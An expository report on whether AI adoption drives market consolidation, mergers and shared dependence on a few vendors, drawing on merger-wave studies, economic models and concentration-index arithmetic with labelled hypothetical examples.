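# AI adoption, mergers and vendor dependence: evidence on market consolidation and its safety consequences

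## The chain of claims, from cost gap to shared failure

A market consolidates when a few owners come to hold most of its sales, usually because some firms buy their rivals or drive them out. Artificial intelligence (AI) could be a new cause, because a firm that uses it well may produce more cheaply than its competitors and then absorb them. AI could also make firms dependent on the same suppliers. If most firms in a trade run on software from one or two suppliers, a fault at one can reach all of them on the same day.

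Accounting shows how the two might connect. Suppose a city has five accounting firms, each with a fifth of the business. One automates much of its bookkeeping, tax preparation and routine audit work, and the other four do not. This is plausible, since CPA Trendlines' *Outlook 2026* (2026), a trade-press report, describes American firms that are starting to use AI for audits and tax preparation. A tax return now costs the automated firm $200 to prepare and each rival $300 (the figures are invented). The $100 difference is a cost gap, the difference in cost per unit between a firm that uses a technology well and a rival that does not.

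The lower-cost firm could cut its prices and win clients one at a time. It could instead buy a rival, move the rival's clients onto its own system and keep up to $100 a return. Or the four rivals could subscribe to the same software by spring, in which case returns get cheaper and no firm buys another. In all three cases, the firms buy their AI from a vendor, which may supply an AI model, a record system or other software. The accounting practices, hospitals or banks that rely on its product are downstream firms.

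### Five claims that must each hold

To get from the $100 gap to a failure that strikes a whole trade, five things have to be true:

1. AI opens cost gaps between downstream firms, and the gaps last.
2. The gaps lead to acquisitions.
3. Merged firms standardise on a few vendors.
4. Firms that share a vendor tend to fail together.
5. Concentration changes how well anyone can oversee the systems.

Whether the gaps last is disputed. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and Competitive Dynamics in Downstream Markets* (2025), a background note for competition authorities, gives arguments on both sides. Adopting AI requires upfront spending on data infrastructure, links to old systems and staff training, but each extra case costs little once the system runs. That favours firms with many cases to spread the cost over. But a small practice can also rent a ready-made model and avoid much of the upfront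 spending, which lowers the size a firm needs in order to compete. If any rival can close the gap with a subscription, the gap gives little reason for a takeover, but the rivals who subscribe may all end up depending on the same vendor. Cheap, easily available AI therefore weakens the case for acquisitions and strengthens the case for shared failure, which makes it hard to present the five claims as a single story.

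Even if the cost gap lasts, it leads to mergers only if the lower-cost firm prefers buying rivals to outcompeting them. Firms also buy each other for many reasons unrelated to technology. The OECD's *Serial Acquisitions and Industry Roll-ups* (2023) separates strategic buyers, who want a stronger position in the trade, from financial ones. A financial buyer can profit because large companies sell for more, relative to their cash flow, than small local ones do. A buyer that acquires ten accounting practices at five times their yearly cash flow and resells them as one company at eight times makes a gain without automating any work. Cheap debt and retiring owners also help these deals happen. The note includes technology as one trigger among several. In American waste collection from the 1970s, new rules brought advances in waste technology, which raised the barriers to entry, and two large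 firms expanded by acquisition.

Such a strategy produces a roll-up, a company built by buying many small firms in one trade and running them on common systems. Roll-ups work best in trades with many small, similar businesses and no dominant firm, such as dentistry and veterinary care. They are already common in accounting, where Thomson Reuters reports more than 40 private-equity platforms that own accounting firms, about half of them pure roll-ups. A merger wave (a cluster of mergers and acquisitions in one industry within a few years) could therefore occur in accounting during the AI boom without AI having caused it. Attributing the wave to AI requires evidence that the cost gap led buyers to acquire firms.

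A merged firm may take years to standardise, even though one system is cheaper to run than three and standardisation sounds like the safest of the five claims. The buyer may leave an acquired practice on its old software because of switching costs, which are whatever a customer must spend or lose to change vendor, including data transfer, retraining and disruption. In cloud computing, *Actions on cloud and business software*, from the CMA, the British competition regulator, points to fees for taking data out and barriers to using one vendor's services with another's. Vendor lock-in occurs when switching costs keep a customer with a vendor it would otherwise leave. The costs that slow a merged firm's move to one system will also keep it on that system afterwards.

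The next step in the chain is from a shared vendor to correlated failure, which means failures that occur together more often than they would if each were independent. This can happen in two ways. The vendor's service may go down and stop work at all its customers, or it may keep running while the same model misreads a new tax rule at all five firms. *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025), by the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities, lists concentration among service providers and correlated market behaviour as separate vulnerabilities. The BIS's *Financial stability implications of artificial intelligence* (2025) gives examples of each, placing reliance on a few dominant providers of AI hardware and cloud services under provider concentration, and wide use of similar models and training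 data under market correlations. The distinction matters because firms can make the same mistake even with different vendors, if the vendors' models learned from much the same data. Sharing a vendor can also lead to different mistakes if each firm adapts and checks the system in its own way.

Researchers use the term monoculture when many decision-makers rely on the same system, or on systems so alike that they err together. The term comes from farming, where one pest can destroy the whole harvest if everyone plants the same crop. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) credits Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) with formalising the problem, in which a shared scoring rule looks best to each decision-maker separately but leaves society worse off than noisier, independent judgements would.

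Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, think the farming analogy persuades people too quickly. Their main example is hiring. If there are 90 jobs and 100 candidates, ten people go without a job whether the employers share one ranking algorithm or use 90 different ones, so a shared algorithm does not shut out more people, though it may shut out different ones. The argument is sound, but it depends on the number of jobs being fixed, and the number of wrong tax returns is not fixed. For accounting, the question is whether errors cluster, so that many clients and firms suffer at once, even if the average number of errors stays the same.

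The claim about oversight is the only one of the five whose direction is unclear from the start. Oversight means the testing, monitoring, correction and stopping of a system by its users, outside auditors or public authorities. One shared system gives an auditor one thing to test, which Hedden and Raghavan consider an advantage of monoculture because discrimination may be easier to find and remove when outcomes depend directly on a single algorithm. But a system is harder to stop when a whole trade needs it back within days. The Financial Stability Board therefore treats substitutability, the ease of replacing a vendor, as something authorities should monitor. Mergers can help or hurt oversight, because a large merged firm can afford specialists to test its vendor's product, but five separate firms give five chances that somebody notices a fault.

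### Two kinds of concentration

These claims involve two kinds of concentration. Ownership concentration is the degree to which a few owners account for most of the sales in a market. Vendor concentration is the degree to which the firms in a market depend on a few vendors, whoever owns those firms. Simple arithmetic shows how much the two can differ.

Competition authorities usually measure ownership concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI). One squares each firm's market share in percent and adds up the squares. As the US Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* explains, the result is near 0 for a market of many small firms and 10,000 for a market with only one. The five accounting firms with 20% each give

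5 × 20² = 2,000.

If two of them merge, the new firm has 40% and the index becomes

40² + 3 × 20² = 1,600 + 1,200 = 2,800.

A merger of firms with shares *a* and *b* adds 2*ab* points, here 2 × 20 × 20 = 800. Under *Guideline 1* of the US Department of Justice's 2023 merger guidelines, a market above 1,800 is highly concentrated, and the authorities presume that a merger harms competition if it adds more than 100 points and leaves the market above 1,800. The firms may try to rebut the presumption. Ferguson (2025), in *Merger Guidelines*, a memo to the staff of the Federal Trade Commission, kept the 2023 guidelines in force.

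Without the merger, all five firms stay independent, but in this case they all buy their AI from one vendor. Clients can still choose among five owners, so the concentration index for the product market stays at 2,000. The index for the vendor market, measured by shares of the five firms' AI spending, is 10,000. The presumption against mergers does not apply, because no accounting firms have merged.

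The table shows these cases and a few others, assuming that each of the original five practices spends the same amount on AI.

| Case | HHI, accounting services | HHI, AI vendors |
|---|---|---|
| Five firms, five vendors | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Two firms merge and keep both their systems | 2,800 | 2,000 |
| Two firms merge and move to one of their two vendors | 2,800 | 2,800 |
| All five merge and keep five systems | 10,000 | 2,000 |
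| Five independent firms, one vendor | 2,000 | 10,000 |

Either number can reach its maximum while the other stays the same, so each kind of concentration needs its own evidence. Proof that AI causes mergers would be little evidence about shared failure, and a regulator who blocked every merger in the city would leave the bottom row unchanged. Shared failure also doesn't require the whole chain, because five firms can end up with the same vendor without a lasting cost gap or any acquisitions.

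A figure for vendor concentration also depends on which layer of the supply chain it measures. The Financial Stability Board divides the generative AI supply chain into chips, cloud computing, training data, pre-trained models and the applications people use. The five firms might buy tax software from five different companies that all rent the same model. The index would then be 2,000 for applications but 10,000 for models, and the accountants may not know that they share a model.

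### Why health records are the usual comparison

People looking for a precedent for these effects of AI adoption tend to turn to electronic health records (EHRs) in American hospitals. An EHR, which some studies call an electronic medical record, is the software in which a hospital or practice keeps patient records, orders and bills. EHRs were health care's last big digital push, and researchers have had decades to study the results. The Washington think tank CEPR likens today's hopes and fears about medical AI to the debate thirty years ago over whether EHRs would cut costs and improve care. Adjerid (2024), in *Comment on Chapters 1 and 2*, recalls the economist David Chan asking at a conference on AI in health care whether research on EHRs had already answered many of the questions being discussed. Adjerid partly agrees, because the value of both technologies depends on whether clinicians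 use them well and whether hospitals rework their procedures. But EHRs mostly digitised records, while AI may replace skilled labour, which could help lean newcomers enter the market or strengthen the position of hospitals with the most data. Another difference is that a federal subsidy programme paid hospitals and doctors to adopt EHRs, whereas the private sector leads on AI, as HFMA, an association of health-care finance managers, observes. The comparison is probably safer for dependence on vendors than for cost gaps.

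### What each kind of evidence can show

An economic model shows only what follows from its assumptions. It can show that a $100 cost gap makes a takeover profitable if the buyer can extend its system to the target's clients, and unprofitable if rivals can copy the system within a year. It cannot show how often real firms are in either position.

Suppose AI use and size are correlated among accounting firms, so that large firms tend to use more AI than small ones. AI may have made those firms large, or they may have had the money for AI because they were already large. Good managers may also both adopt AI early and buy up rivals, in which case AI did not cause the purchases.

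A before-and-after comparison with a control group, which economists call difference-in-differences, does better. *Life Sequence Transformer* (2025) recounts the famous example, Card and Krueger's 1994 study of the minimum wage. New Jersey raised its minimum from $4.25 to $5.05 in April 1992. Card and Krueger compared the change in fast-food employment there between February and November with the change in neighbouring Pennsylvania over the same months. The effects of weather or a recession that hit both states alike would cancel out.

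In an invented example, takeovers rise from 2 a year per hundred firms to 7 in cities where a leading firm automates, and from 4 to 6 in cities where no firm does. The estimated effect of automation is the difference between the two rises, 5 minus 2, or 3. The groups may start from different levels, but the estimate assumes that they share a trend, so that without automation, takeovers in the automating cities would also have risen by 2, which nobody can observe. *What makes a study design quasi-experimental?* (2025) stresses that the method rests on this assumption of parallel trends where an experiment would rest on random assignment, and that the assumption depends on the scale. If takeovers would have grown by the same percentage in both groups, the automating cities would have gone from 2 to 3, and the effect is 4. Researchers can make a weaker assumption, as *CausalReasoningBenchmark*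 (2026) explains, that trends are parallel only among cases that are alike in, say, size. Even this assumption fails if firms automate because they already plan to buy their rivals, as they may.

In a laboratory test, researchers control the conditions. They can give the same thousand tax files to ten AI models, count how often the models go wrong on the same files, and then swap one component to see whether the overlap changes. This is the cleanest way to find out whether shared components cause shared errors, but it leaves out the accountant who might have caught the error and doesn't measure which models firms buy.

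A case report describes one event in which a vendor's system failed and customers stopped work. It proves that such a failure can happen and often shows how. It can't be used to estimate how often such failures happen, because nobody reports the days without one. Collecting more reports only partly helps, because the news covers a single fault that stops five hundred firms but misses most of five hundred separate faults that each stop one.

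## Economic models of when a cost gap leads to takeovers

*The Industrial Revolution in Services* (Hsieh and Rossi-Hansberg, 2023) presents an influential model of how technology makes service firms bigger, but it hardly mentions mergers. It starts from the fact that restaurants and hospitals have to serve people near where they live, so a restaurant chain grows by opening in more towns, whereas a carmaker can expand in one plant. One of its examples is the Cheesecake Factory, whose cooks develop new dishes in a central kitchen in California. The kitchen managers of all the restaurants come there to learn the recipes, and seven weeks later the dishes are on every menu. The central kitchen costs much the same for 20 restaurants as for 200.

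### Paying once to be cheaper everywhere

*Essays on the Economics of Health Care, Productivity, and Market Structure* (Lite 2021), a Harvard dissertation, applies the model to hospitals. A hospital system pays a fixed cost F to exist and another fixed cost f in each town where it operates. Its productivity A is the same in every town. Patients regard the systems as similar but not identical, and a parameter σ, greater than 1, measures how readily they substitute one for another. A system's operating profit in a town, before it pays f, is proportional to A^(σ−1). The system operates wherever that profit exceeds f, so a more productive system can serve towns where less productive ones would lose money.

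Now a new technology arrives, such as an advanced EHR. It multiplies productivity by h, which is greater than 1, and it multiplies the fixed cost F by h^η (h to the power η). The parameter η therefore governs how steeply the fixed cost climbs with the gain in productivity. Operating profit in each existing town grows by a factor of h^(σ−1), and some towns that were not worth serving before now are. The system adopts if

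extra profit in its present towns + profit in newly worthwhile towns > (h^η − 1) × F.

The right-hand side is the same for every system, but the left-hand side is larger for more productive systems because they have more towns and earn more in each. Systems above some level of productivity therefore adopt the new technology and expand, while the rest keep the old one.

As a hypothetical example, let σ be 3, h be 1.25 and η be 4, with F at $10 million a year and f at $1 million. Adopting the technology raises productivity by 25%, which multiplies operating profit by 1.25² ≈ 1.56. It also multiplies the fixed cost F by 1.25⁴ ≈ 2.44, adding $14.4 million a year. The leading system has ten hospitals that each make an operating profit of $4 million, so it would gain $22.5 million and adopts. A weaker system whose ten hospitals make $2.25 million each would gain only $12.7 million, so it doesn't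 adopt. Without the technology, the leader would make $0.8 million in a small town, too little to cover the local fixed cost f. With it, the leader would make $1.25 million there, so it enters.

The model doesn't distinguish between a firm that enters a market by building a facility and one that buys an existing facility. Lite describes f as the cost of doing either. The choice makes a large difference to ownership concentration. In the city with five equal accounting firms, the HHI falls from 2,000 to 1,667 if an outside chain opens an office and all six firms end up the same size. It stays at 2,000 if the chain buys one of the five, and it rises if one of the five buys another. The model can therefore predict expansion by the leaders but not a merger wave.

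This also explains how markets can become more concentrated nationally and less concentrated locally, a pattern Hsieh and Rossi-Hansberg find in American data from 1977 to 2013. The top firms' share of national employment grew because they entered more places, while the average size of their establishments shrank. The biggest local firm's share of employment in each industry fell by about 20% in the largest cities and 35% in the smallest. Measured by sales, however, local concentration rose in the largest cities.

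Some of the expansion came through purchases. Steward Health Care, another of their examples, began in 2010 when a private-equity fund bought six Catholic hospitals in Boston. By 2019 it had 38 hospitals, all on a common medical data platform. Steward went bankrupt in 2024, so rapid growth on a shared system does not prove a lasting cost advantage.

How well the model fits AI depends largely on η, which is high if firms must build their own systems and low if they can rent a finished product. Hsieh and Rossi-Hansberg show that cheap technology need not make firms more equal. When firms can choose how much of the technology to adopt, the more productive ones adopt more, and national concentration rises most where η is low. Cheap AI returns firms to their earlier relative positions only if they all get much the same package and use it equally well.

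The model also fits dentistry better than accounting, because accountants can serve clients from a distance, for example by exchanging tax returns by email. Firms that can work this way have no new towns to expand into, so they invest less in such technologies than local service firms with the same sales and fixed costs.

### Takeovers as a way to move assets

Lite uses the model to predict that systems with advanced technology will buy hospitals with poor technology, and that the acquired hospitals will then upgrade faster than they would have alone. Lite finds this faster upgrading in hospital data. The predictions also require that a system have a reason to buy a working hospital and bring its technology there.

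Jovanovic and Rousseau (2002), in *The Q-Theory of Mergers*, supply one by treating a takeover as a purchase of used equipment. A firm with capital K and technology z produces an output of z × K. A buyer applies its own z to everything it acquires, so if the buyer has technology z₁ and the target has z₂ and capital K₂, the merger raises output by

(z₁ − z₂) × K₂.

The best deals pair a very good buyer with a very poor target. If all firms were equally good, nobody would buy anybody.

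In the model, a firm can grow by ordering new equipment or by buying a competitor. Takeovers have a high fixed cost, perhaps for lawyers and negotiations, but once a firm has paid it, each extra unit of growth is fairly cheap. A firm therefore invests directly unless it plans to grow a lot. Among listed American firms from 1971 to 2000, acquisitions overtook direct investment when a firm was about doubling its capacity.

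The theory is named after Q, the ratio of a firm's market value to the value of its assets. Q should be high for firms with good technology. Jovanovic and Rousseau estimate that spending on acquisitions responds 2.6 times as strongly to Q as direct investment does. This supports the theory only modestly, because their equation accounts for about 2% of the variation in how much firms acquire.

For AI, the paper's assumption to worry about is "No markets for z", where z is a firm's technology. If a firm can't buy better technology separately, assets have to move to the firm that has it. AI that firms can rent appears to break this assumption outright. But z could be the ability to reorganise an office around the software, which no vendor rents out, and in that case the reason for takeovers survives.

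Jovanovic and Rousseau (2002), in *Mergers as Reallocation*, extend the idea to a whole economy in which a new technology arrives unexpectedly. Old capital can move to the new technology in two ways. The firm that owns it can close and sell it off, or be acquired by a firm that already uses the new technology. New investment also adds new-technology capital. At first few firms use the new technology, so there are few buyers and most of the adjustment happens through closures. Acquisitions rise as these firms grow, then fall as the old capital runs out, which produces a merger wave.

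Their comparison of two eras gives the theory mixed support. Sectors whose use of electricity grew fastest in the 1920s also had the most takeovers, with a correlation of 0.74, but for information technology in the 1990s the correlation was only 0.22. The published version, *Mergers as Reallocation* (Jovanovic and Rousseau, 2008), also reports that closures preceded mergers more clearly during electrification. The earlier *Mergers and Technological Change* (Jovanovic and Rousseau, 2001) found that merger waves are shorter when technological change is more dramatic. If AI follows this pattern, few takeovers in the early years would be weak evidence that none are coming. But the reallocation model leaves out monopoly power and assumes that every takeover improves the use of assets, so it can't be used to judge whether customers gain.

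### A takeover with numbers

An invented example shows how much depends on whether the target can get the technology some other way. A target sells 1,000 units a year at a price of 110. Each unit costs it 100, so it earns 10,000. The buyer's AI brings the cost down to 80, which is the same 25% rise in productivity as in the hospital example. The takeover adds

(100 − 80) × 1,000 = 20,000

a year before integration costs. The target's owners should refuse any offer worth less than 10,000 a year and the buyer should refuse to pay more than 30,000, which leaves 20,000 to bargain over.

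Now suppose the target can rent the same AI for 5 a unit. Its cost falls to 85 with no takeover, and the purchase adds only

(85 − 80) × 1,000 = 5,000,

which is the rental fee that a buyer with its own AI saves. If the buyer rents from the same vendor on the same terms, its cost is 85 too and the takeover adds nothing. Many downstream firms are probably in this position, since few build their own models.

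Renting may close only part of the gap, however. If the target's staff get half the saving from the same software, the target's cost is 95, including the fee of 5, and a more skilled buyer that owns its AI can still add 15,000. A takeover is therefore worth more when vendors can sell less of the advantage.

Integration costs also affect whether a takeover is worthwhile. Suppose that moving the target's clients, data and staff to the buyer's system costs 30,000 once. The buyer recovers this in a year and a half if the cost gap is 20,000 a year, and in six years if it is 5,000. If a rental offer shrinks the gap from 20,000 to 5,000 after the first year, the buyer needs three years. A buyer that expects AI to become easier to rent should therefore hesitate even when today's gap is wide.

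The buyer can also undercut the target instead of buying it. At a price of 99, the target loses money on every unit it sells. If all the target's customers switch, the buyer earns 19,000 from them. But it usually has to give its existing customers the same price. If it already sells them 1,000 units at 110, it earns 11,000 less from them, so its net gain is only 8,000. If it bought the target for 10,000 a year, it could keep the price at 110 and gain 20,000, less integration costs.

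A newcomer with only 100 customers, by contrast, would lose just 1,100 on existing sales by lowering its price. Undercutting would then bring in 17,900, nearly as much as a takeover, without the work of integrating another firm. This suggests that established firms will buy rivals and newcomers will cut prices. Price cuts are also much better for customers. The threat of a price cut can also make a takeover cheaper, because the target's owners can no longer count on their 10,000 a year once they believe that the buyer will charge 99.

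The remaining option is to license the technology to the target. At a licence fee of 19 a unit, the target's cost is 99 instead of 100, so it gains 1,000 a year and the licensor collects 19,000. The licensor gets almost the whole benefit of a takeover without having to merge the two firms. However, it may be training a competitor, and it can't charge 19 if a vendor offers something similar for 5. A firm that licenses its AI to rivals also becomes their vendor, so vendor concentration may rise even if no firm changes owner.

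### When smaller firms adopt too

*Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?* (Firooz, Leduc and Liu, 2026, August draft) models a whole economy in which AI spreads, whereas the takeover example covers two firms at one moment. Firms differ in productivity, and each decides whether to pay a fixed cost to use AI. The most productive firms, which are also the largest, adopt first.

When AI gets cheaper, large firms that already use it use more of it, produce at lower cost and gain market share. Meanwhile, some smaller firms find that AI is now worth the fixed cost, and they take share back. While few firms use AI, the large users' gains outweigh the effect of new adoption, and concentration rises. Once about 15% of firms have adopted AI, adoption by smaller firms outweighs those gains, and concentration falls. About 18% of American businesses now use AI, according to the Census Bureau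 survey that Firooz and colleagues rely on, so they expect further adoption to reduce concentration.

The same hump appears if the fixed cost falls instead of the price of AI. It also appears when firms can improve AI with their own data, even though this might be expected to favor large firms throughout. When cheaper AI drives adoption, the average markup (the gap between price and cost) keeps rising in the model even as concentration falls, because costs drop faster than prices at firms that use AI.

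The model covers market shares but not mergers, since the number of downstream firms is fixed and none can buy another, close or start up. It is also static, so it compares finished states of the economy and leaves out the years in between. During those years, a large adopter could buy small firms that have not adopted yet, before they have a chance to win back any share. But if the small firms' owners expect to catch up soon, they may hold out for a higher price.

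The comparison of 15% with 18% is unreliable. Once Firooz and colleagues have fitted the model to American data, 15.2% of the firms in it use AI, not 18%, which puts today's economy almost exactly at the peak. The model still predicts that more adoption lowers concentration, but a small error could reverse that prediction. The survey also counts a business as a user if it has AI in any business function. An office that drafts its emails with a chatbot counts, although its costs may barely have changed. If only deeper use lowers costs, the country could still be at a stage where more adoption raises concentration.

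The measure of concentration probably also affects where the peak falls. The main measure is the share of sales held by the top 10% of firms. Because the largest firms adopt first, nearly all early adopters are in that group, and their gains raise its share. New adopters can take sales from the group only after adoption spreads beyond it. The hump also appears when the measure is the top 1% of firms, so the shape doesn't depend on which of the two is used. Neither measure is very useful in a small local market, such as a city with five accounting firms, because 10% of the firms there is less than one firm.

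Two other assumptions help small firms. The first is that the fixed cost of adopting is proportional to a firm's productivity, so less productive firms pay less. In Hsieh and Rossi-Hansberg's model, by contrast, a new technology costs every firm the same. If a small practice has to spend as much as a chain on legal review or data cleaning, small firms will adopt later and concentration will probably rise for longer. The second assumption is that there are many AI makers and new ones enter whenever profits cover the cost of entry, so vendor concentration can't arise and no vendor can raise its price on a customer who has no alternative.

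### Cheap at first, dearer later

Klemperer (2005), in *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, explains how switching costs affect prices when customers buy repeatedly. Vendors compete hard for new customers, with introductory offers or even prices below cost, because each customer they win will be profitable later.

In the simplest case, switching costs do customers no harm. Suppose it costs a vendor 50 a year to serve an accounting practice, and changing vendors costs the practice 30. In the second year the current vendor can charge just under 80, because switching to a rival that charges 50 would cost the practice 80 in total. Vendors anticipate this and compete for the future profit of 30 by cutting the first-year price to 20. Over two years the practice pays 100, the same as it would without switching costs.

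Klemperer thinks the outcome is usually worse than that. A vendor that wins no customers this year can still attract a few of its rivals' least attached customers next year, so it doesn't need to give up all its future profit in discounts now. Customers who expect to pay more later are also less attracted by a low price now, so vendors have less reason to offer one. The pattern of prices also distorts what people buy. If printers are cheap and ink is expensive, people buy a fancier printer than they should and then print too little. An AI vendor that charged little for installation and a lot for each document would distort customers' choices in the same way.

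Klemperer expects switching costs to raise vendors' profits on balance, but concedes there is little convincing evidence from real markets. In *Coordination and Lock-In*, a long survey of the theory, Farrell and Klemperer (2006) also judge that switching costs are more likely to raise average prices than lower them. A contract that set all future prices would remove much of the problem, but contracts often set only current prices.

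Vendor lock-in doesn't always protect the largest vendor. A vendor that must charge old and new customers the same price prefers to keep it high if it has many old customers, which lets a small entrant win the new ones. Klemperer calls this the "fat-cat" effect, and it tends to shrink large market shares. But an entrant that needs to win many existing customers at once faces a much harder task, because each must bear the cost of switching. A new AI vendor might do well among newly founded practices and still fail to win a merged firm with 500 staff.

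The pull towards a single vendor is stronger when customers also benefit from using the same product, which economists call a network effect. Hospitals would benefit in this way if they could exchange records only within one vendor's system. Farrell and Klemperer describe competition between incompatible systems as unstable at first, then tipping towards one of them, after which new vendors find it hard to enter the market. Early customers' choices then bind later customers, who may have wanted a different system. Farrell and Klemperer think firms probably choose incompatibility too often, and favour public policy that encourages compatible products.

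Introductory prices also affect how much a buyer gains from a takeover. When the target rents AI for 5 a unit, a buyer with its own AI gains only 5,000 a year. If the vendor raises the fee to 15 once the target depends on its system, the target's cost rises to 95 a unit and the buyer's gain rises to 15,000 a year. A buyer that rents from the same vendor gains nothing from the increase unless its size earns it a discount. Such a discount gives firms a reason to merge even when none of them uses AI better than the others.

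## Studies of past merger waves and of what mergers achieved

Mergers come in waves, but deregulation triggered the most closely studied waves more often than new technology did. *The impact of industry shocks on takeover and restructuring activity* (Mitchell and Mulherin, 1996) compared 51 American industries between 1982 and 1989 and found more takeovers in those that had larger economic shocks. In about half of the industries, at least half of the takeover activity fell within two years, according to the summary of that study in *Stock merger activity and industry performance* (Meng and Vijh, 2021). Mitchell and Mulherin traced the clusters to deregulation, volatile energy prices, foreign competition and new ways of financing takeovers, and did not list new production technology as a cause.

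### Shocks and cheap capital

Harford (2005), in *What drives merger waves?*, sorted all bids worth at least $50 million from 1981 to 2000 into 48 industries and found each industry's busiest two-year period in each decade. He then distributed the same number of bids randomly over the decade 1,000 times. He counted the real period as a wave if it held a larger share of the decade's bids than the busiest two years in 95% of the random versions. In health care, 36% of the 161 bids of the 1990s came in the two years from May 1996, above the 27% threshold for a wave. He identified 35 waves in 28 industries, which averaged 34 bids during a wave and about 8 in an ordinary two-year period.

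Harford measured shocks by how far an industry's sales, profits, employment and similar figures had moved, in either direction, in the previous year. Large movements made a wave more likely, but only when capital was easy to raise. He judged this from share valuations in the industry and from the gap between the interest rate on business loans and the rate at which banks lend to each other. Easy access to capital would explain why all but two of the 35 waves began in 1985–87 or 1996–99, even though the shocks were more spread out over time. The model predicts waves weakly, since the correlation between its predicted probabilities and the actual waves is only 0.24.

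If AI follows this pattern, credit conditions may determine when a merger wave starts. A wide cost gap would lead to few deals while credit is expensive, and a rush of deals after a rate cut would be poor evidence that the gap had just widened.

Harford also searched news reports for the reasons people gave at the time. They included deregulation for 9 of the 35 waves and technical change, such as information technology or the internet, for about 6. Two of those, in banking and communications, also involved deregulation. Technology was the whole explanation only in the computer industry.

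Several other merger waves responded to consolidation elsewhere. Health-care providers merged to bargain with insurers, and makers of medical equipment merged partly to offer a broad range to hospitals that had themselves merged. In machinery, large manufacturers reduced their number of suppliers, and acquirers combined many of the small suppliers in roll-ups. These cases suggest a link missing from the chain from cost gap to shared failure. When downstream firms merge, their vendors may merge too, so ownership concentration can raise vendor concentration even if no customer changes its software.

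Technology plays a larger part when mergers are measured by deal value. Andrade, Mitchell and Stafford (2001), in *New Evidence and Perspectives on Mergers*, attribute nearly half of merger activity since the late 1980s to deregulation. Krolikowski and Okoeguale, in *Economic Shocks, Competition and Merger Activity*, examined 6,943 deals between listed companies from 1980 to 2009. Deregulated industries accounted for 31% of deal value in the 1980s and 51% in the 1990s. The share of high-tech industries rose from 18% to 38% over the same period and was 39% in the 2000s. But "high-tech" here means industries that spend heavily on research, such as software and pharmaceuticals, so it would include a merger of two AI vendors but not a merger of two accounting practices that use AI.

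Krolikowski and Okoeguale came close to testing whether gaps between firms lead to takeovers. They found more mergers in the high-tech industries when firms differed more in the quality of their production technology, but no such association in the deregulated industries. The high-tech result fits Jovanovic and Rousseau's theory that good firms buy bad ones, though it is only a correlation among firms that mostly make technology rather than adopt it.

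Deregulation also led struggling firms to merge. *Merger waves following industry deregulation* describes buyers and targets that had both been performing poorly and had too much capacity, and that merged to shrink. AI could have the same effect if it leaves accounting practices with more staff and offices than they need. Two weak practices might then merge to close one of their offices, even if neither had a cost advantage.

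### Deals paid for with overpriced shares

The rival account explains merger waves without a shock. Shleifer and Vishny proposed in 2003 that managers whose shares are overpriced use them to buy companies whose shares are less overpriced. In their theory, the target's managers accept this payment because they plan to sell their shares soon. Rhodes-Kropf and Viswanathan offered a version without short-sighted managers. In it, the target's managers know that their company's shares are overpriced but can't tell how much of the error is common to the whole market. They therefore underestimate how overpriced the bidder is and mistake part of a generous bid for real gains from the merger.

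Rhodes-Kropf, Robinson and Viswanathan, in *Valuation waves and merger activity*, tested these ideas on mergers between listed companies from 1978 to 2001, with about 4,000 targets. They estimated what each company would be worth at its sector's usual valuation and treated the difference from its actual price as mispricing. Mispricing explained about 15% of merger activity across sectors, but it was much better at explaining who bought whom. During waves, the most overpriced fifth of bidders accounted for as much as 65% of merger activity.

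This method would wrongly classify a company as overpriced if its better technology justified a price above its sector's average. Rhodes-Kropf and colleagues respond that, once they set aside short-run pricing errors, companies with low long-run value relative to the book value of their assets tended to buy companies with high long-run value. This result is awkward for Jovanovic and Rousseau, because if share prices identify the firms with good technology, high-value companies should have bought low-value ones.

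Harford replies that purchases of single divisions for cash also rose during the waves, and that the buyers were often the same firms that were bidding with shares. A manager who only wanted to spend overpriced shares would have no reason to pay cash. In his data, valuations also stop predicting waves once the model includes economic shocks and the cost of capital.

Later evidence gives the mispricing theory more support. Meng and Vijh ranked 12 broad industries by how unusually high their level of share-financed mergers was, and compared their returns from 1989 to 2018. The most active industry beat the least active by 13.5% over the three years before the ranking, then lagged it by 10.3% over the three years after. Gugler, Mueller and Yurtoglu (2005), in *The determinants of merger waves*, found some support for both kinds of explanation but more for those in which managers don't maximise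 profits or markets misprice shares.

Both accounts probably explain some of the deals, so it is hard to infer the effect of AI from a count of mergers. A boom in AI shares would let some companies buy others with highly valued shares, whether or not AI had lowered their costs. Knowing how buyers paid would help distinguish the two explanations. Mispriced shares can't explain a cash purchase of a small practice, although cheap debt can. Neither data set has much on such purchases, since Harford left out bids under $50 million and Rhodes-Kropf and colleagues left out unlisted companies.

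### What better owners changed

Japanese cotton spinning around 1900 is one of the best-documented cases of firms improving the mills they bought. *Acquisitions, Productivity, and Profitability* (Braguinsky, Ohyama and colleagues, 2015) uses yearly records of every mill's machines, workers, raw cotton and yarn, measured in physical units, from 1896 to 1920. In those years, 73 deals transferred 95 mills, some of them more than once. The few firms that did most of the buying increased their share of the industry's capacity from a quarter to half.

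Mills that were later acquired had newer machines than the buyers' own mills and, while running, turned cotton into yarn just as efficiently. But they were much less profitable, because they held more unsold or unpaid-for yarn and let their machines stand idle more often. Many of the big buyers had entered the industry early and had older equipment, but they had learned to manage sales and had good relations with the trading houses. After a purchase, stocks of unsold yarn fell, the machines ran more, and both productivity and profit rose.

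This is nearly the reverse of Lite's prediction that hospital systems with advanced technology will buy hospitals with poor technology. The cotton finding fits rented AI fairly well, since a practice may have the latest model and still gain little from it. The cotton firms also bought mills because it was often the faster way to grow, as new machines took almost two years on average to arrive from abroad. That reason doesn't apply to AI subscriptions, which start the same day.

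In *Do Mergers and Acquisitions Improve Efficiency?*, Demirer and Karaduman (2024) studied 3,515 changes in the ownership of American power plant generators between 2000 and 2023. They measured efficiency directly, as the fuel a generator burns for each unit of electricity. Efficiency rose by 2% on average after an acquisition. It rose by 5% when the plant's direct owner changed and not at all when only the parent company changed. The improvement began about five months after the deal and levelled off after eighteen.

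Demirer and Karaduman find no sign that the new owners spent more on equipment. Within a year, 55% of the acquired plants had a new manager, and outages fell by a third. Changing the manager without changing the owner had no comparable effect, so the knowledge behind the improvement seems to have come with the new owner's organisation. Practice also helped, since buyers that made many acquisitions achieved gains 5.8 percentage points larger than those of other buyers.

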